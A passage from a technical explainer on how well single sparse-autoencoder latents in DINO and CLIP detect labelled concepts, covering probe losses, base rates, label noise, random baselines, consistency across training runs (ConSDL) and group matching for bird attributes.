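where H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). H is the entropy of a yes-or-no question, a measure of uncertainty. It is zero when the answer is certain and reaches its maximum, ln 2 ≈ 0.693, when both answers are equally likely. L_min is the conditional entropy of the label given the latent, meaning the average uncertainty that remains once one knows whether the latent is active. If t equals f, the latent carries no information about the label, both shares are one half, and the loss is ln 2.

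A real probe usually does worse. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) explains that a probe's expected cross-entropy equals the conditional entropy plus a term that grows as the probe's probabilities move away from the true ones. This term is never negative, but it can be large. Suppose a latent is active on 77.4% of positives and silent on 77.4% of negatives. Its lowest possible loss is 0.534, but a probe that treated every signal from it as 95% certain would score 0.717, which is worse than guessing. The weight penalty in the SPARC probes makes their predictions underconfident, which also raises the loss. Apart from chance variation in small test sets, a reported loss is therefore an upper limit on the remaining uncertainty.

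### Two different latents with the same loss

With 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative images, we can compare that latent with one that is active less often but never on a negative image.

| | Equal-error latent | Precise latent |
|---|---|---|
| Active on positives | 774 | 390 |
| Active on negatives | 226 | 0 |
| Recall | 0.77 | 0.39 |
| Precision | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy | 77% | 69% |
| Lowest loss | 0.534 | 0.534 |

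For the equal-error latent, p_on is 0.774 and p_off is 0.226. Both have an entropy of 0.534, so the loss is 0.534. For the precise latent, p_on is 1, so the images that activate it add nothing to the loss. The other 1,610 images, 80.5% of the total, include 610 positives, so p_off is 0.379 and its entropy is 0.664. Multiplying that entropy by 0.805 also gives a loss of 0.534.

If the label is "chair", the equal-error latent could be one for indoor scenes, which is related to chairs but doesn't isolate them. The precise latent could be one for office chairs, which cleanly detects part of the concept, as feature splitting would produce. These two cases support opposite answers to whether single latents detect concepts, and the loss doesn't distinguish them.

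Assuming equal error rates on positives and negatives still gives a convenient common scale. Under that assumption, the SPARC versions range from about 75% correct (a loss of 0.565) to 81% (0.490). With independent SAEs, DINO and CLIP's image encoder are both at 78%. The best USAE result, a loss of 0.637, corresponds to about 67%, but it would also fit a latent that is active on 15% of positives and no negatives. A loss of 0.535 means that the latent removes 23% of the initial uncertainty about the label, and a loss of 0.637 means that it removes 8%.

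### What the average hides

These conversions use the average loss over 432 labels as if it were the loss for one typical label. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues report a standard error of 0.0049 for CLIP's image encoder under full SPARC. Multiplying this by the square root of 432 gives the standard deviation between labels, about 0.10. A loss one standard deviation below the average is about 0.43, or 84% correct with equal errors, and one standard deviation above is about 0.64, or 67%. Some of this spread is noise from labels with only 15 test images. For DINO with independent SAEs, the standard deviation is larger, about 0.13, so the average is an even less accurate estimate of the loss for any particular concept.

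The average loss is also not the loss at the average accuracy, because entropy doesn't change in proportion to accuracy. In an extreme case, 99 of the 432 labels could have a perfect latent and the other 333 could have none better than guessing. The average loss would then be 0.534, which converts to 77% accuracy, but the actual average accuracy would be 61%. The standard errors rule this case out, since it would need a standard deviation of 0.29. If half the labels had losses 0.10 above the average and half had losses 0.10 below it, the average accuracy would be 76%, so the conversion is only slightly off here. A more serious limitation is that the average doesn't show which concepts have a good latent.

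### Rare concepts and false alarms

Balancing the test set removes the concept's base rate, the share of ordinary images that contain it. If the base rate is π, precision is

πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

Suppose 1% of images contain the concept, so 1,000 out of 100,000 are positive. The equal-error latent is active on 774 of these and on 22,374 of the 99,000 negatives, so its precision falls from 77% to about 3%. The precise latent is active on 390 positives and no negatives, so its precision stays at 100%.

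The SPARC test includes labels much rarer than this. A label with 50 positives among 112,699 images has a base rate of 0.04%. The equal-error latent would flag about 25,500 images to find 39 of those 50.

Keeping all the negatives gives the two latents different scores. At a base rate of 1%, a probe that ignored the latent would have a loss of 0.056. The equal-error latent could reduce this to 0.049 and the precise one to 0.037, so they remove 12% and 34% of the uncertainty, whereas both removed 23% in the balanced set. Average precision, the usual estimate of AUPRC, separates them further, at 0.03 for the equal-error latent and 0.40 for the precise one, where chance is 0.01.

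*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) found the same weakness in a broader test of 18 scores for how well a description fits a unit. One check deleted a random half of a concept's positive labels, so that the unit responded to about twice as many images as the label covered. A reliable score should then fall. One score averages a unit's accuracy on positives and its accuracy on negatives, which gives the two classes equal weight, as SPARC's balancing does. It fell noticeably for only 64% of units. F1 fell for 94%, and AUPRC for 99% when it treated the labels as the truth and the unit as the detector. The paper attributes most failures to rare concepts. It did not test cross-entropy on balanced samples, but L_min should have the same weakness because it depends only on t and f.

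If a latent is never active on negatives, that is only weak evidence that it is precise when few negatives were tested. With no false alarms among 50 negatives, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 6% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). At a base rate of 1%, that rate would reduce the precise latent's precision to about 6%. The SPARC sets for the rarest labels contain just 50 negatives, including those used for training and selection, so we can't tell from them whether a latent is precise enough to search ordinary photographs.

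### Discarding the strength of a latent

If the SPARC probes received on-off inputs, as one part of its appendix describes, they ignored how strongly each latent responded. The cost depends on how much of the signal is in the strength. Here is a latent that is often weakly active on images without the concept:

| Latent value | Positive images | Negative images |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 10 | 40 |
| Weak | 20 | 55 |
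| Strong | 70 | 5 |

The latent is active on 90 positives and 60 negatives, so counting every activation as a detection is right for 65% of images. With on-off inputs, the lowest loss a probe can reach is 0.63. A probe that could distinguish weak from strong values would reach a loss of 0.43, and counting only strong values as detections would be right for 82.5% of images. An experimenter using on-off inputs would therefore report a fairly good latent as poor.

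Binarising a latent can never make it more informative, because no function of a variable carries more information about something else than the variable itself does. This is the data processing inequality, which *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) reviews. The inequality applies to the best possible probe, but a fitted probe may still do better with binarised latents. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), a study of language models, cites a finding by Gallifant and colleagues that binarising latents with a threshold improved probe performance. A likely reason is that a logistic curve has only one slope, so a few extreme values can distort the fit, and a well-chosen threshold removes them. The SPARC threshold is always zero, which is the wrong place to cut in the example above.

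Klotz and colleagues deliberately binarise latent activations to penalise latents that respond strongly to one concept and weakly to another, which they treat as a failure to separate the two. That makes sense for testing whether a latent stands for one concept, but it is too strict for testing whether a latent can detect one, because a user could set a higher threshold.

### Which latents get a probe

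The SPARC shortlist ranks latents by recall alone, so the equal-error latent (recall 0.77) comes ahead of the precise one (0.39), although their losses are equal. The shortlist has 20 places, so the precise latent gets a probe only if fewer than 20 other latents are active on more than 39% of the positives. Each image has up to 64 active latents, so as many as 164 latents could reach that rate.

The rule works worst for concepts that an SAE has split across several latents. If the SAE divides "chair" among latents for office chairs, armchairs and benches, the list may include none of them, and the reported loss would then be for a latent that detects rooms.

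SAEBench, a benchmark for SAEs on language models, instead selects the latents that are most informative about the label, according to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). This criterion uses the negatives as well as the positives, so a latent that is active on everything ranks low. With on-off inputs, a shortlist isn't necessary, because t and f determine the lowest loss. Counting them for all 8,192 latents takes little compute, since it requires no fitting. For a rare label with only 35 positive training images, however, some latents will fit well by luck, and a search through all of them may pick one of these over a better latent.

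### Missing labels

Some of a latent's apparent errors are probably errors in the labels. *The Open Images Dataset V4* (Kuznetsova, Rom et al., 2018) describes how the test images were labeled. An image classifier proposed labels with a confidence above 0.5, and people confirmed or rejected each one. If nobody checked a label for an image, we don't know whether it applies. To estimate how many classes this procedure missed, two experts searched 100 random images for objects from the 600 classes that have bounding boxes. The labels covered 43% of the classes present, or 59% when the experts ignored objects that were very small or mostly hidden.

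The SPARC protocol draws its negatives at random, and its description does not limit them to images where a person has confirmed that the object is absent. Some negatives may therefore contain the object, and the effect on the loss depends on how common the object is. If 40% of images contain it and the labels cover 43% of those, then 27.5% of the unlabelled images contain it too. A perfect latent would be marked wrong on all of these and would have a loss of 0.33. For an object in 1% of images, with the same label coverage, only 0.6% of the unlabelled images contain it, and the loss would be about 0.02. Missing labels thus mainly affect the loss for common things such as clothing and trees.

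The real effect is probably smaller than this, because Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues used version 7 of the dataset. Kuznetsova and colleagues report that version 5 had already raised the number of boxes per test image from 5.0 to 7.5. There may also be a bias in the other direction, because the positives are mostly objects that a neural network recognised with some confidence, which may make them easier than average for DINO and CLIP too.

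### The best of 8,192 random latents

Scoring the chosen latent on new images removes any advantage it got from fitting the original images by chance. A good score still doesn't show that training the SAE helped, because a large dictionary of random directions will also contain some that are related to the concept, and they will still be related to it on new images.

A rough calculation shows how well the best of 8,192 random directions might detect a concept. DINO's embeddings have 1,024 dimensions, so the cosine between a random direction and a fixed concept direction is typically about 1/√1024, or 0.03, in size. The largest of 8,192 such cosines is about 0.12. Suppose the embeddings vary equally in all directions, and images with and without the concept lie six standard deviations apart along the concept direction, which is far enough for a dense probe to be almost always right. Along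 the best random direction, the two groups are then about 0.7 standard deviations apart. A threshold halfway between them would be right for about 64% of images, for a loss of about 0.65. Real embeddings do not vary equally in all directions, so the true figure could be quite different. But 0.65 is close to the USAE losses of 0.637 to 0.649, and without a random baseline we can't tell whether the USAE latents beat random ones.

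In language models, the baseline can be strong. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B while keeping either the encoder or the decoder directions at their random starting values. In one of their settings, with 73,728 latents to choose from, the best single latent had an average accuracy of 0.70 in a fully trained SAE, 0.70 with a random decoder and 0.65 with a random encoder, where guessing would give 0.50. They conclude that a dictionary's size alone can inflate probe scores. The SPARC dictionaries are much smaller, so the inflation may be smaller too. Klotz and colleagues correct for it in vision by subtracting the score of an untrained SAE of the same size.

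### Figures to ask for

To judge whether single latents detect concepts, a reader first needs the precision and recall for each concept, measured at the concept's natural base rate. These figures would distinguish the latent that responds to office chairs from the one that responds to indoor scenes. The reader also needs the number of positive images to judge how far to trust these figures.

Interpreting a latent's loss also requires the loss of a dense probe on the same images. If the dense probe's loss is 0.10, the embedding contains 0.59 of the 0.69 nats of information about the label, and a latent with a loss of 0.535 captures only 27% of that. If the dense probe's loss is 0.45, perhaps because the object is usually tiny, the same latent captures 65% of the available information. The first result would be a failure of the latent, while the second would mostly reflect the limits of the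 embedding or the labels.

Running the same search on an untrained SAE would show how much of the score comes from having thousands of candidate latents. The experimenter should also train each SAE with several random seeds, because the standard errors in the SPARC table measure variation between labels, not between training runs. The gap of 0.003 between DINO and CLIP's image encoder could easily change sign with another seed.

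## One latent against five, and the same latent across training runs

Unlike the SPARC test, *Beyond SAEs* measures scores among all the negative images and includes repeated training runs. The paper is mainly about repeatability. Two SAEs trained on the same embeddings can end up with quite different latents, and the paper introduces a training method, ConSDL, that makes them more alike. It uses a single-unit probe only to check that ConSDL doesn't make latents worse detectors, but the check covers 1,808 categories and seven kinds of SAE, on both CLIP and DINOv2. It also shows how much a probe gains from using five latents instead of one.

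### The probe on six image datasets

The researchers trained their SAEs on vectors from about 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. CLIP ViT-B/16 and DINOv2-B/14 each compute these 768-number vectors near the end of the network, one for the class token and one for each patch. The largest dictionaries have 16 × 768 = 12,288 latents, with about 128 active for each vector. The seven kinds of SAE are ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, Matryoshka, MP-SAE, iSAE and ConSDL. MP-SAE selects latents one at a time, each time choosing the one that best fits what the earlier ones left unexplained. iSAE is a version of TopK whose latents can take negative values, and ConSDL has no encoder.

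The labels come from six datasets: ImageNet (objects), SUN397 (scenes), Food-101 (dishes), DTD (textures), Caltech-256 (objects) and RAF-DB (emotions on faces). The probe works as follows:

1. Each category becomes a yes-or-no task against all the other categories in its dataset.
2. Using 50 training images per category, the researchers divide each latent's values by its mean non-zero value. They then rank the latents by the absolute difference between their mean on the category and their mean on the rest.
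3. For the one-latent score, they rank the test images by the absolute value of the top latent, without fitting a classifier.
4. For the five-latent score, they fit a logistic regression to the top five latents.
5. They compute the AUPRC on the full validation or test set, with every negative included.

Unlike the SPARC protocol, this one uses the negatives to choose latents, keeps the strength of each response and leaves rare categories rare. It doesn't include a dense probe as a ceiling for the scores or an untrained SAE as a random baseline.

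| SAE | CLIP, one latent | CLIP, five latents | DINOv2, one latent | DINOv2, five latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| TopK | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| BatchTopK | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Matryoshka | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| MP-SAE | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| iSAE | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| ConSDL | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.50 |

These scores are averages over the six datasets and three training runs, and they vary little between runs (the standard deviation is at most 0.02). When every image has exactly one label, the average chance score is 1 divided by the number of categories. This is 0.001 for ImageNet and averages about 0.03 over the six datasets, mostly because the emotion dataset has only seven categories. Apart from iSAE's, the single latents score between 0.42 and 0.52, at least 14 times chance.

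### Large differences between datasets

The averages combine very different results. For TopK, the scores by dataset are:

| Dataset | Categories | Chance | CLIP, one latent | CLIP, five latents | DINOv2, one latent | DINOv2, five latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| SUN397 | 397 | 0.003 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Food-101 | 101 | 0.010 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
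| DTD | 47 | 0.021 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Caltech-256 | 256 | 0.004 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| RAF-DB | 7 | 0.14 | about 0.46 | 0.52 | about 0.37 | 0.40 |

The one-latent figures for RAF-DB follow from the overall averages and could be off by 0.05.

An average AUPRC of 0.31 on ImageNet is better than it looks, because each class has only 50 of the 50,000 validation images. With a class this rare, an on-off latent's AUPRC is roughly its precision times its recall. A latent that is active on 28 of the 50 images and on 22 of the other 49,950 has a precision and recall of 0.56, and so an AUPRC of 0.31. The equal-error latent from the previous section, which is active on 77% of positives and 23% of negatives, would score 0.003. For the average to reach 0.31, many classes must have a far more selective latent than that. On a balanced set like SPARC's, the latent with 28 hits could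 reach a loss of 0.44, lower than any of the SPARC averages. The two tests aren't quite comparable, though, since an ImageNet photograph usually shows one main object, while Open Images scenes are often cluttered.

ImageNet and Caltech-256 both label objects, but single latents score more than twice as high on Caltech-256, probably because ImageNet divides its classes more finely. ImageNet has more than 100 breeds of dog, and a latent that responded equally to five similar breeds and to nothing else would score only about 0.2 for each. Caltech-256 has broader categories, so fewer of the negatives would activate the same latent. A latent's score thus depends on what the negatives contain, as Gurnee and colleagues found with politicians.

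The two models also differ in ways that fit their training. CLIP's latents are better at detecting dishes and facial emotions, which captions often name. DINOv2's are better at detecting textures, which is consistent with Oquab and colleagues' argument that captions lose fine visual detail. The gap for textures is small with one TopK latent (0.52 against 0.48) but grows to 0.10 with five.

### Which latent the rule selects

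The scores may still understate how well the best single latent can do, because latents are selected by one measure and scored by another. The selection rule compares a latent's average activation on the category with its average activation on the rest, giving both groups equal weight, whereas AUPRC penalises every false alarm among thousands of negatives.

For example, suppose two on-off latents are candidates for an ImageNet class. The first is active on 80% of the class's images and 10% of the others, a difference of 0.70. The second is active on 60% of the class's images and 0.05% of the others, a difference of just under 0.60. The rule selects the first latent. But on 50 images of the class and 49,950 others, the first latent has 40 true positives and 4,995 false positives, for an AUPRC of 0.007, while the second has 30 true positives and 25 false positives, for an AUPRC of 0.33. If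 activations vary in strength, the first latent may do better, provided it responds much more strongly to the class than to other images. Selecting latents by their AUPRC on the training images would avoid the problem.

*ConceptScope* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2025), whose evaluation *Beyond SAEs* follows, used SAE latents to look for biases in image datasets, such as ImageNet showing about 75% of its leatherback turtles on beaches. This required evidence that a latent's value shows whether a concept is present. The study trained an SAE on patch and class-token vectors from the larger CLIP ViT-L/14, averaged each latent over the patches of an image, and tested the best latent for each attribute in six labelled datasets. The mean AUPRC was 0.76, with 0.89 for objects, 0.85 for facial attributes, 0.83 for backgrounds, 0.82 for actions, 0.59 for emotions and 0.57 for textures.

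Most of the difference between 0.76 and the averages in *Beyond SAEs* comes from the choice of datasets. For instance, there are only two kinds of background, land and water, so chance is 0.5. The gap is smaller for textures and emotions, which appear in both studies: 0.57 against 0.48 for textures, and 0.59 against about 0.46 for emotions (comparing with TopK on CLIP). Either the larger CLIP model or the better selection rule could explain the remaining gap.

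Choi and colleagues also compared their latents with two captioning models, BLIP-2 and LLaVA-NeXT, using a language model to decide whether each caption implied the attribute. The latents had a mean F1 of 0.72, against 0.43 and 0.58 for the captions. This comparison favours the latents, because labelled images were used to choose each latent and set its threshold, while the captioning models had no such help. A harder test would compare the latents with CLIP's own text embedding of the attribute's name, which can detect the attribute without an SAE. Choi and colleagues computed the similarity between this embedding and each image's embedding, but used it as a substitute for the true labels. The similarity had a correlation of 0.71 with the latents' values, so the two agree fairly well, but this doesn't show which is the better detector.

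### What the other four latents add

Using five latents instead of one raises the average AUPRC by 0.03 to 0.10 for every SAE except iSAE. We might expect larger gains if SAEs commonly split a category among several latents with little overlap. For example, if five latents each perfectly detected a different fifth of a category, each would have an AUPRC of 0.2 alone, and together they would reach 1.0. The observed gains rule out such splitting as the usual case, but it could still occur for particular categories.

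Even the modest gains from using five latents are not all due to splitting. The one-latent score uses the latent's value directly, while the logistic regression fits a weight to each of the five. When the target concept is golden retrievers, for example, the regression can give a negative weight to a Labrador latent and so remove false alarms from a latent that responds to both breeds. This improves the score, but it doesn't mean that the Labrador latent contains part of the golden retriever concept. Extra latents can also add nothing because they respond to the same images as the first.

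A larger dictionary doesn't seem to help much. On CLIP, TopK scores 0.45 with one latent and 0.54 with five when the dictionary has 3,072 latents, about 32 of them active. With 12,288 latents and about 128 active, it scores 0.46 and 0.53. MP-SAE gains more, from 0.44 to 0.49 with one latent, mainly because its ImageNet score rises from 0.28 to 0.42.

iSAE needs a different explanation. Its one-latent score is 0.24 for both models, about half that of the other SAEs, but with five latents it almost catches up. A likely cause is the sign of its latents. iSAE keeps the values that are largest in size, whether positive or negative, so one latent can stand for beaches when positive and for something unrelated, such as kitchens, when negative. The one-latent score takes the absolute value and so merges the two meanings. The logistic regression receives the raw values and can tell them apart. This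 is an inference from the protocol, and *Beyond SAEs* doesn't test it. Ranking the images by the signed value, in whichever direction the training images favour, would be a simple check.

A rough calculation shows that the effect could be large enough. Suppose a latent is positive for 30 of the 50 images in a class, equally strong but negative for 500 images outside the class, and zero for the rest. Ranking the images by signed value puts the 30 first and gives an AUPRC of 0.60, but ranking them by absolute value mixes the 30 with the 500 and lowers the AUPRC to 0.03.

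### Language tasks and ordinary probes

*Beyond SAEs* repeats the test on two small language models, Pythia-160M and GPT-2 Small, with 113 yes-or-no text tasks. It uses AUROC, the probability that a random positive example ranks above a random negative one, where chance is 0.5. One latent scores between 0.67 and 0.75, and five score between 0.74 and 0.80.

iSAE is not an outlier on these tasks. This may seem to count against the explanation based on sign, but AUROC is much less sensitive to the problem. In the example with 500 false alarms, taking the absolute value lowers AUROC only from 0.802 to 0.795. The order of the other methods changes as well. MP-SAE has the highest five-latent scores on both vision models and the lowest on both language models, so there is no best SAE for probing in general.

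The 113 tasks come from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, which tested whether SAE probes improve on ordinary ones. It compared two sets of methods for classifying a language model's activations. The first had five standard methods, from logistic regression to small neural networks, and the second added probes on 16 or 128 SAE latents. Each task used the method that did best on validation data, and separate test data gave the score. With up to 1,024 training examples per task, that method was an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. SAE probes also brought no average gain when training examples were scarce or one class was rare, or in a direct comparison with logistic regression when some labels were wrong.

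On eight tasks, the test texts differed systematically from the training texts, for example because they were in another language. Logistic regression on the activations generally handled this shift better than an SAE probe. However, an SAE probe sometimes generalised better when it used a single latent with the right meaning instead of a group that fit the training data more closely. For detecting the phrase "living room", one of the eight top latents seemed to respond to mentions of living rooms and another to materials in scientific experiments. A probe on the latent that a language model ranked most relevant scored 0.024 higher on the test texts than a probe on all eight. On a task about logical entailment, the gain was 0.052.

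These results are for language models and may not hold for DINO or CLIP. Without a dense probe on those two models, the question remains open.

### Matching latents between runs

A single-unit probe selects its latent separately in each training run, so it doesn't show whether the runs found the same latent. According to *Beyond SAEs*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) showed that SAEs that differ only in their random seed can learn substantially different dictionaries. The seed determines the initial weights and the order of the training data, neither of which depends on what DINO or CLIP represents.

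Comparing two runs requires first pairing their latents, as does comparing SAEs trained separately for DINO and CLIP. The usual method computes the cosine between the decoder directions of every latent in the first run and every latent in the second, then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine. Suppose latent A1 has cosines of 0.90 with B1 and 0.80 with B2, while latent A2 has cosines of 0.85 with B1 and 0.10 with B2. Pairing A1 with its closest match, B1, leaves A2 with B2 and gives an average cosine of 0.50. The best pairing matches A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for an average of 0.825.

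*Beyond SAEs* reports two measures for the paired latents. Decoder cosine similarity is their average cosine:

DCS = (1/m) Σ_j cos(d_j, d′_π(j))

where m is the number of latents, d_j is the direction of latent j in the first run, and d′_π(j) is the direction of its partner in the second. The other measure, mean coefficient correlation (MCC), is the average correlation between the values that the two partners take on the same inputs. Two latents can point in similar directions and still be active on different images, because their values also depend on the encoder and on competition from other latents.

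Neither measure has a baseline of zero in practice, because among thousands of latents there will always be some that are roughly similar. In the paper's tests on artificial data, pairs of TopK dictionaries that had learned almost none of the 12,288 true directions still had a DCS of 0.15, with an MCC of 0.01.

For CLIP with 12,288 latents and about 128 active, the results are:

| SAE | One-latent AUPRC | DCS | MCC |
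|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| TopK | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| BatchTopK | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Matryoshka | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| MP-SAE | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| iSAE | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| ConSDL | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.66 |

In a separate comparison in the paper, with the same settings, ConSDL has an MCC of 0.74 and iSAE has 0.59. ConSDL ranks first in both comparisons, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

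On DINOv2, TopK has a DCS of 0.58 and an MCC of 0.53 in the same configuration, and Matryoshka has 0.35 and 0.30. Smaller dictionaries are far more repeatable across training runs. With about 32 active latents on DINOv2, TopK's DCS is 0.90 for 3,072 latents, 0.75 for 6,144 and 0.50 for 12,288. The 3,072-latent dictionary also does as well in the single-unit probe as the largest one in the first table, so someone who only needs detectors for common categories has little reason to prefer the larger dictionary.

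### How different latents can get the same score

The Matryoshka SAEs on CLIP have a DCS of only 0.27, but their one-latent AUPRC is 0.42 and barely changes between runs. So scores can be stable even when the latents differ from run to run. Choi and colleagues also found stable scores across four training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.01, but this doesn't show whether the runs used similar latents.

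Part of the explanation is geometric. Suppose the best latent for golden retrievers in each of two runs has a cosine of 0.75 with the ideal direction, and the remaining parts of the two latents are unrelated. Their cosine with each other is then 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.56, which happens to be the TopK average. In the simplified model used above for random directions, the ideal direction separates images with and without the concept by six standard deviations. Each of these latents separates them by 4.5, so a threshold halfway between the groups is right for about 99% of images. Both latents are good detectors, but they would make different mistakes. For example, one might also respond to wheat fields and the other to teddy bears.

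The probe also uses at most 15% of the 12,288 latents, one for each of 1,808 categories, while DCS and MCC average over all of them. The chosen latents could be more consistent than the rest, since common categories probably have a strong influence on the embeddings. *Beyond SAEs* doesn't report their consistency separately, though it would be much better evidence than the overall averages of whether "the cat latent" is a discovery about CLIP or a product of one training run.

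Consistency between training runs is imperfect evidence that an SAE has found the true directions. In the artificial data, where those directions are known, the correlation between agreement across runs and agreement with the truth was 0.90 for DCS and 0.99 for MCC. In one exception, some of 3,072 true directions occurred much more often than others, and MP-SAE runs agreed with one another at a DCS of 0.60 but with the truth at only 0.25. The MCC was 0.12 in both comparisons and would have revealed the failure. Near-duplicate latents can also raise DCS. MP-SAE has about 2,600 of them on CLIP, which may be why its directions match well across runs while its values do not. If several latents point almost the same way, each run can activate a different one.

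### Tying latents to the data

One way to make training runs agree is to restrict the directions latents can take. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel et al., 2025) does this, according to *Beyond SAEs*. The method clusters the embeddings and builds the decoder directions from the cluster centres, keeping each direction within the convex hull of the data, so that it is a weighted average of data points. Two runs with different seeds start from the same embeddings, so their directions have less room to differ.

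*Beyond SAEs* leaves Archetypal SAE out of its comparison because attempts to include it did not give stable results in the paper's settings. The comparison therefore doesn't show how Archetypal SAE ranks against ConSDL. The unstable results don't refute the original claim of better stability, because the two studies differ in dictionary size, sparsity and training.

### Solving for each embedding separately

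ConSDL puts the blame on the encoder. An ordinary SAE computes all its latent values in one pass. The researchers suspected that errors in these values lead to errors in the decoder directions during training, and that the errors differ from run to run. Their method therefore drops the encoder and finds the values for each embedding by solving a small optimisation problem. Each training step has three parts:

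1. With the decoder directions fixed, an iterative solver finds the non-negative latent values z that minimise ½‖x − W_dec z − b‖² + λ‖z‖₁.
2. The penalty λ makes all these values too small, so a second calculation adjusts the active ones without the penalty. It can't activate any new latents.
3. With the values fixed, the decoder directions change to reduce the reconstruction error. A further penalty pushes apart latents that are active on the same input and point in similar directions.

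The striped cat from the first section shows what the solver does. Its embedding was (1.28, 1.54), and the directions were (1, 0) for cats, (0.6, 0.8) for stripes, (0, 1) for grass and (−0.8, 0.6) for wheels. With λ = 0.1 and b = 0, the values are:

| Latent | Encoder, before selection | Solver | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| cats | 1.28 | 0.06 | 0.125 |
| stripes | 2.00 | 1.86 | 1.925 |
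| grass | 1.54 | 0 | 0 |
| wheels | −0.10 | 0 | 0 |

Unlike the encoder, the solver sets the values of all the latents together. The stripes latent accounts for most of the embedding, which leaves a little of the cat direction and nothing for the grass latent to reconstruct. The adjusted values reconstruct the embedding exactly, but the cat value is still small because this method also optimises reconstruction.

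The artificial data partly support the diagnosis. A ReLU SAE with 3,072 latents found nearly all the true directions (a cosine of 0.98), but its values had a correlation of only 0.83 with the true ones. Keeping the same directions and solving for the values raised the correlation to 0.975. With 12,288 latents, the SAE learned mostly wrong directions, and solving for the values raised the correlation only from 0.157 to 0.168. ConSDL recovered the directions in that setting with a cosine of 0.98 because it used the solver throughout training.

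Averaged over nine combinations of dictionary size and sparsity, ConSDL has a DCS of 0.78 on CLIP and 0.84 on DINOv2, compared with 0.67 and 0.73 for TopK. Its MCC is 0.73 on CLIP and 0.78 on DINOv2, compared with TopK's 0.63 and 0.69. With 12,288 latents on CLIP and about 32 active, however, MP-SAE has a higher DCS than ConSDL, 0.69 to 0.64, though a much lower MCC.

The researchers also tuned ConSDL partly on the outcome measure, DCS. For ConSDL and the ReLU SAE, they tried several sparsity penalties and kept the one with the highest product of DCS and the share of latents that were neither dead nor duplicated. They set the sparsity of the other SAEs directly. This gives ConSDL some advantage, but it also beat the best competitor at several other settings when the researchers varied them for a small dictionary on CLIP. With 12,288 latents, ConSDL takes 8.0 microseconds on an H100 GPU to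 compute the latent values for one CLIP vector, compared with 0.35 for TopK, and takes about ten times as long to train.

In the single-unit probe, ConSDL, the more consistent dictionary, brings a small gain for CLIP (0.52, compared with 0.49 for the next best) and none for DINOv2. With five latents, it falls behind MP-SAE on both models, and the paper's examples suggest that overlap between its latents is the reason. Where a ReLU SAE has one latent for beer bottles, ConSDL has five related ones, including latents for bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses. These respond to different parts of a picture but often to the same pictures, with an overlap between 0.36 and 0.57. One of them may therefore detect beer in an image almost as well as all five together.

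Some of ConSDL's recurring latents match none of the categories. One responds to animals of any species in close physical contact, such as nuzzling, grooming or huddling. It appeared in all three training runs on CLIP, and the first run's latent had cosine similarities of 0.75 and 0.79 with its matches in the other two. The six datasets have no label for animals touching, so this latent does not raise the SAE's score on the probe.

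## Bird attributes and everyday objects: one latent or a group

On the six datasets in *Beyond SAEs*, five latents detected categories only slightly better than one did. Most of those categories are whole objects, dishes or scenes. A label such as "striped belly" is more demanding because it combines a pattern with a body part and applies to birds of many species. Klotz and colleagues tested whether a single latent can detect such attributes or whether a small group is needed. They also edited photographs to change only one attribute and checked whether the matching latents changed too.

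### The labels and the SAEs

The bird labels come from CUB-200-2011, a Caltech dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Its technical report, *CUB 200 2011*, sorts the 312 yes-or-no attributes into 28 groups, such as belly colour, which has 15 options. For everyday objects, Klotz and colleagues used the 80 object classes of MS-COCO, a dataset of photographs of cluttered scenes. The classes include giraffes and umbrellas.

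They took one vector per photograph, the final class token, from CLIP ViT-L/14 and from DINOv2 ViT-S/14. L and S stand for "large" and "small", so the models differ in size as well as training, and a gap between them may not come from CLIP's captions. They trained four kinds of SAE on each model's embeddings of each dataset: TopK, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU, which learns a separate activation threshold for every latent.

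The dictionaries had between 128 and 4,096 latents, far fewer than those in *Beyond SAEs*. The two smallest had fewer latents than the 384 dimensions of a DINOv2 ViT-S embedding. In all but the JumpReLU SAEs, about 32 latents were active per photograph, to match the 32 attributes that annotators gave the average CUB photograph.

### From one latent to a group

For one-to-one matching, Klotz and colleagues treat each latent as either on or off, compute its F1 score for an attribute, and keep the latent with the highest score. The same latent can be the best match for several attributes. For example, a latent for yellow might match yellow crowns, heads and throats.

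Their method for finding groups, Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit (FBMP), adds latents one at a time:

1. Start with an empty group and treat every image that has the attribute as unexplained.
2. Find the latent that best matches the unexplained images.
3. Add it to the group, which counts as active whenever at least one of its latents is active (a logical OR). If this doesn't raise the group's F1 on the original labels, drop the latent and stop.
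4. Remove the images that activate the new latent from the unexplained set, and return to step 2 until the group reaches its maximum size.

Step 2 uses a variant of F1 that can favour precision P over recall R:

F_β = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

With β = 1 this is F1, and with β = 0.5 precision counts for more. Precision matters more for a latent in a group because the other latents can detect images it misses, but combining them with OR can't remove its false positives.

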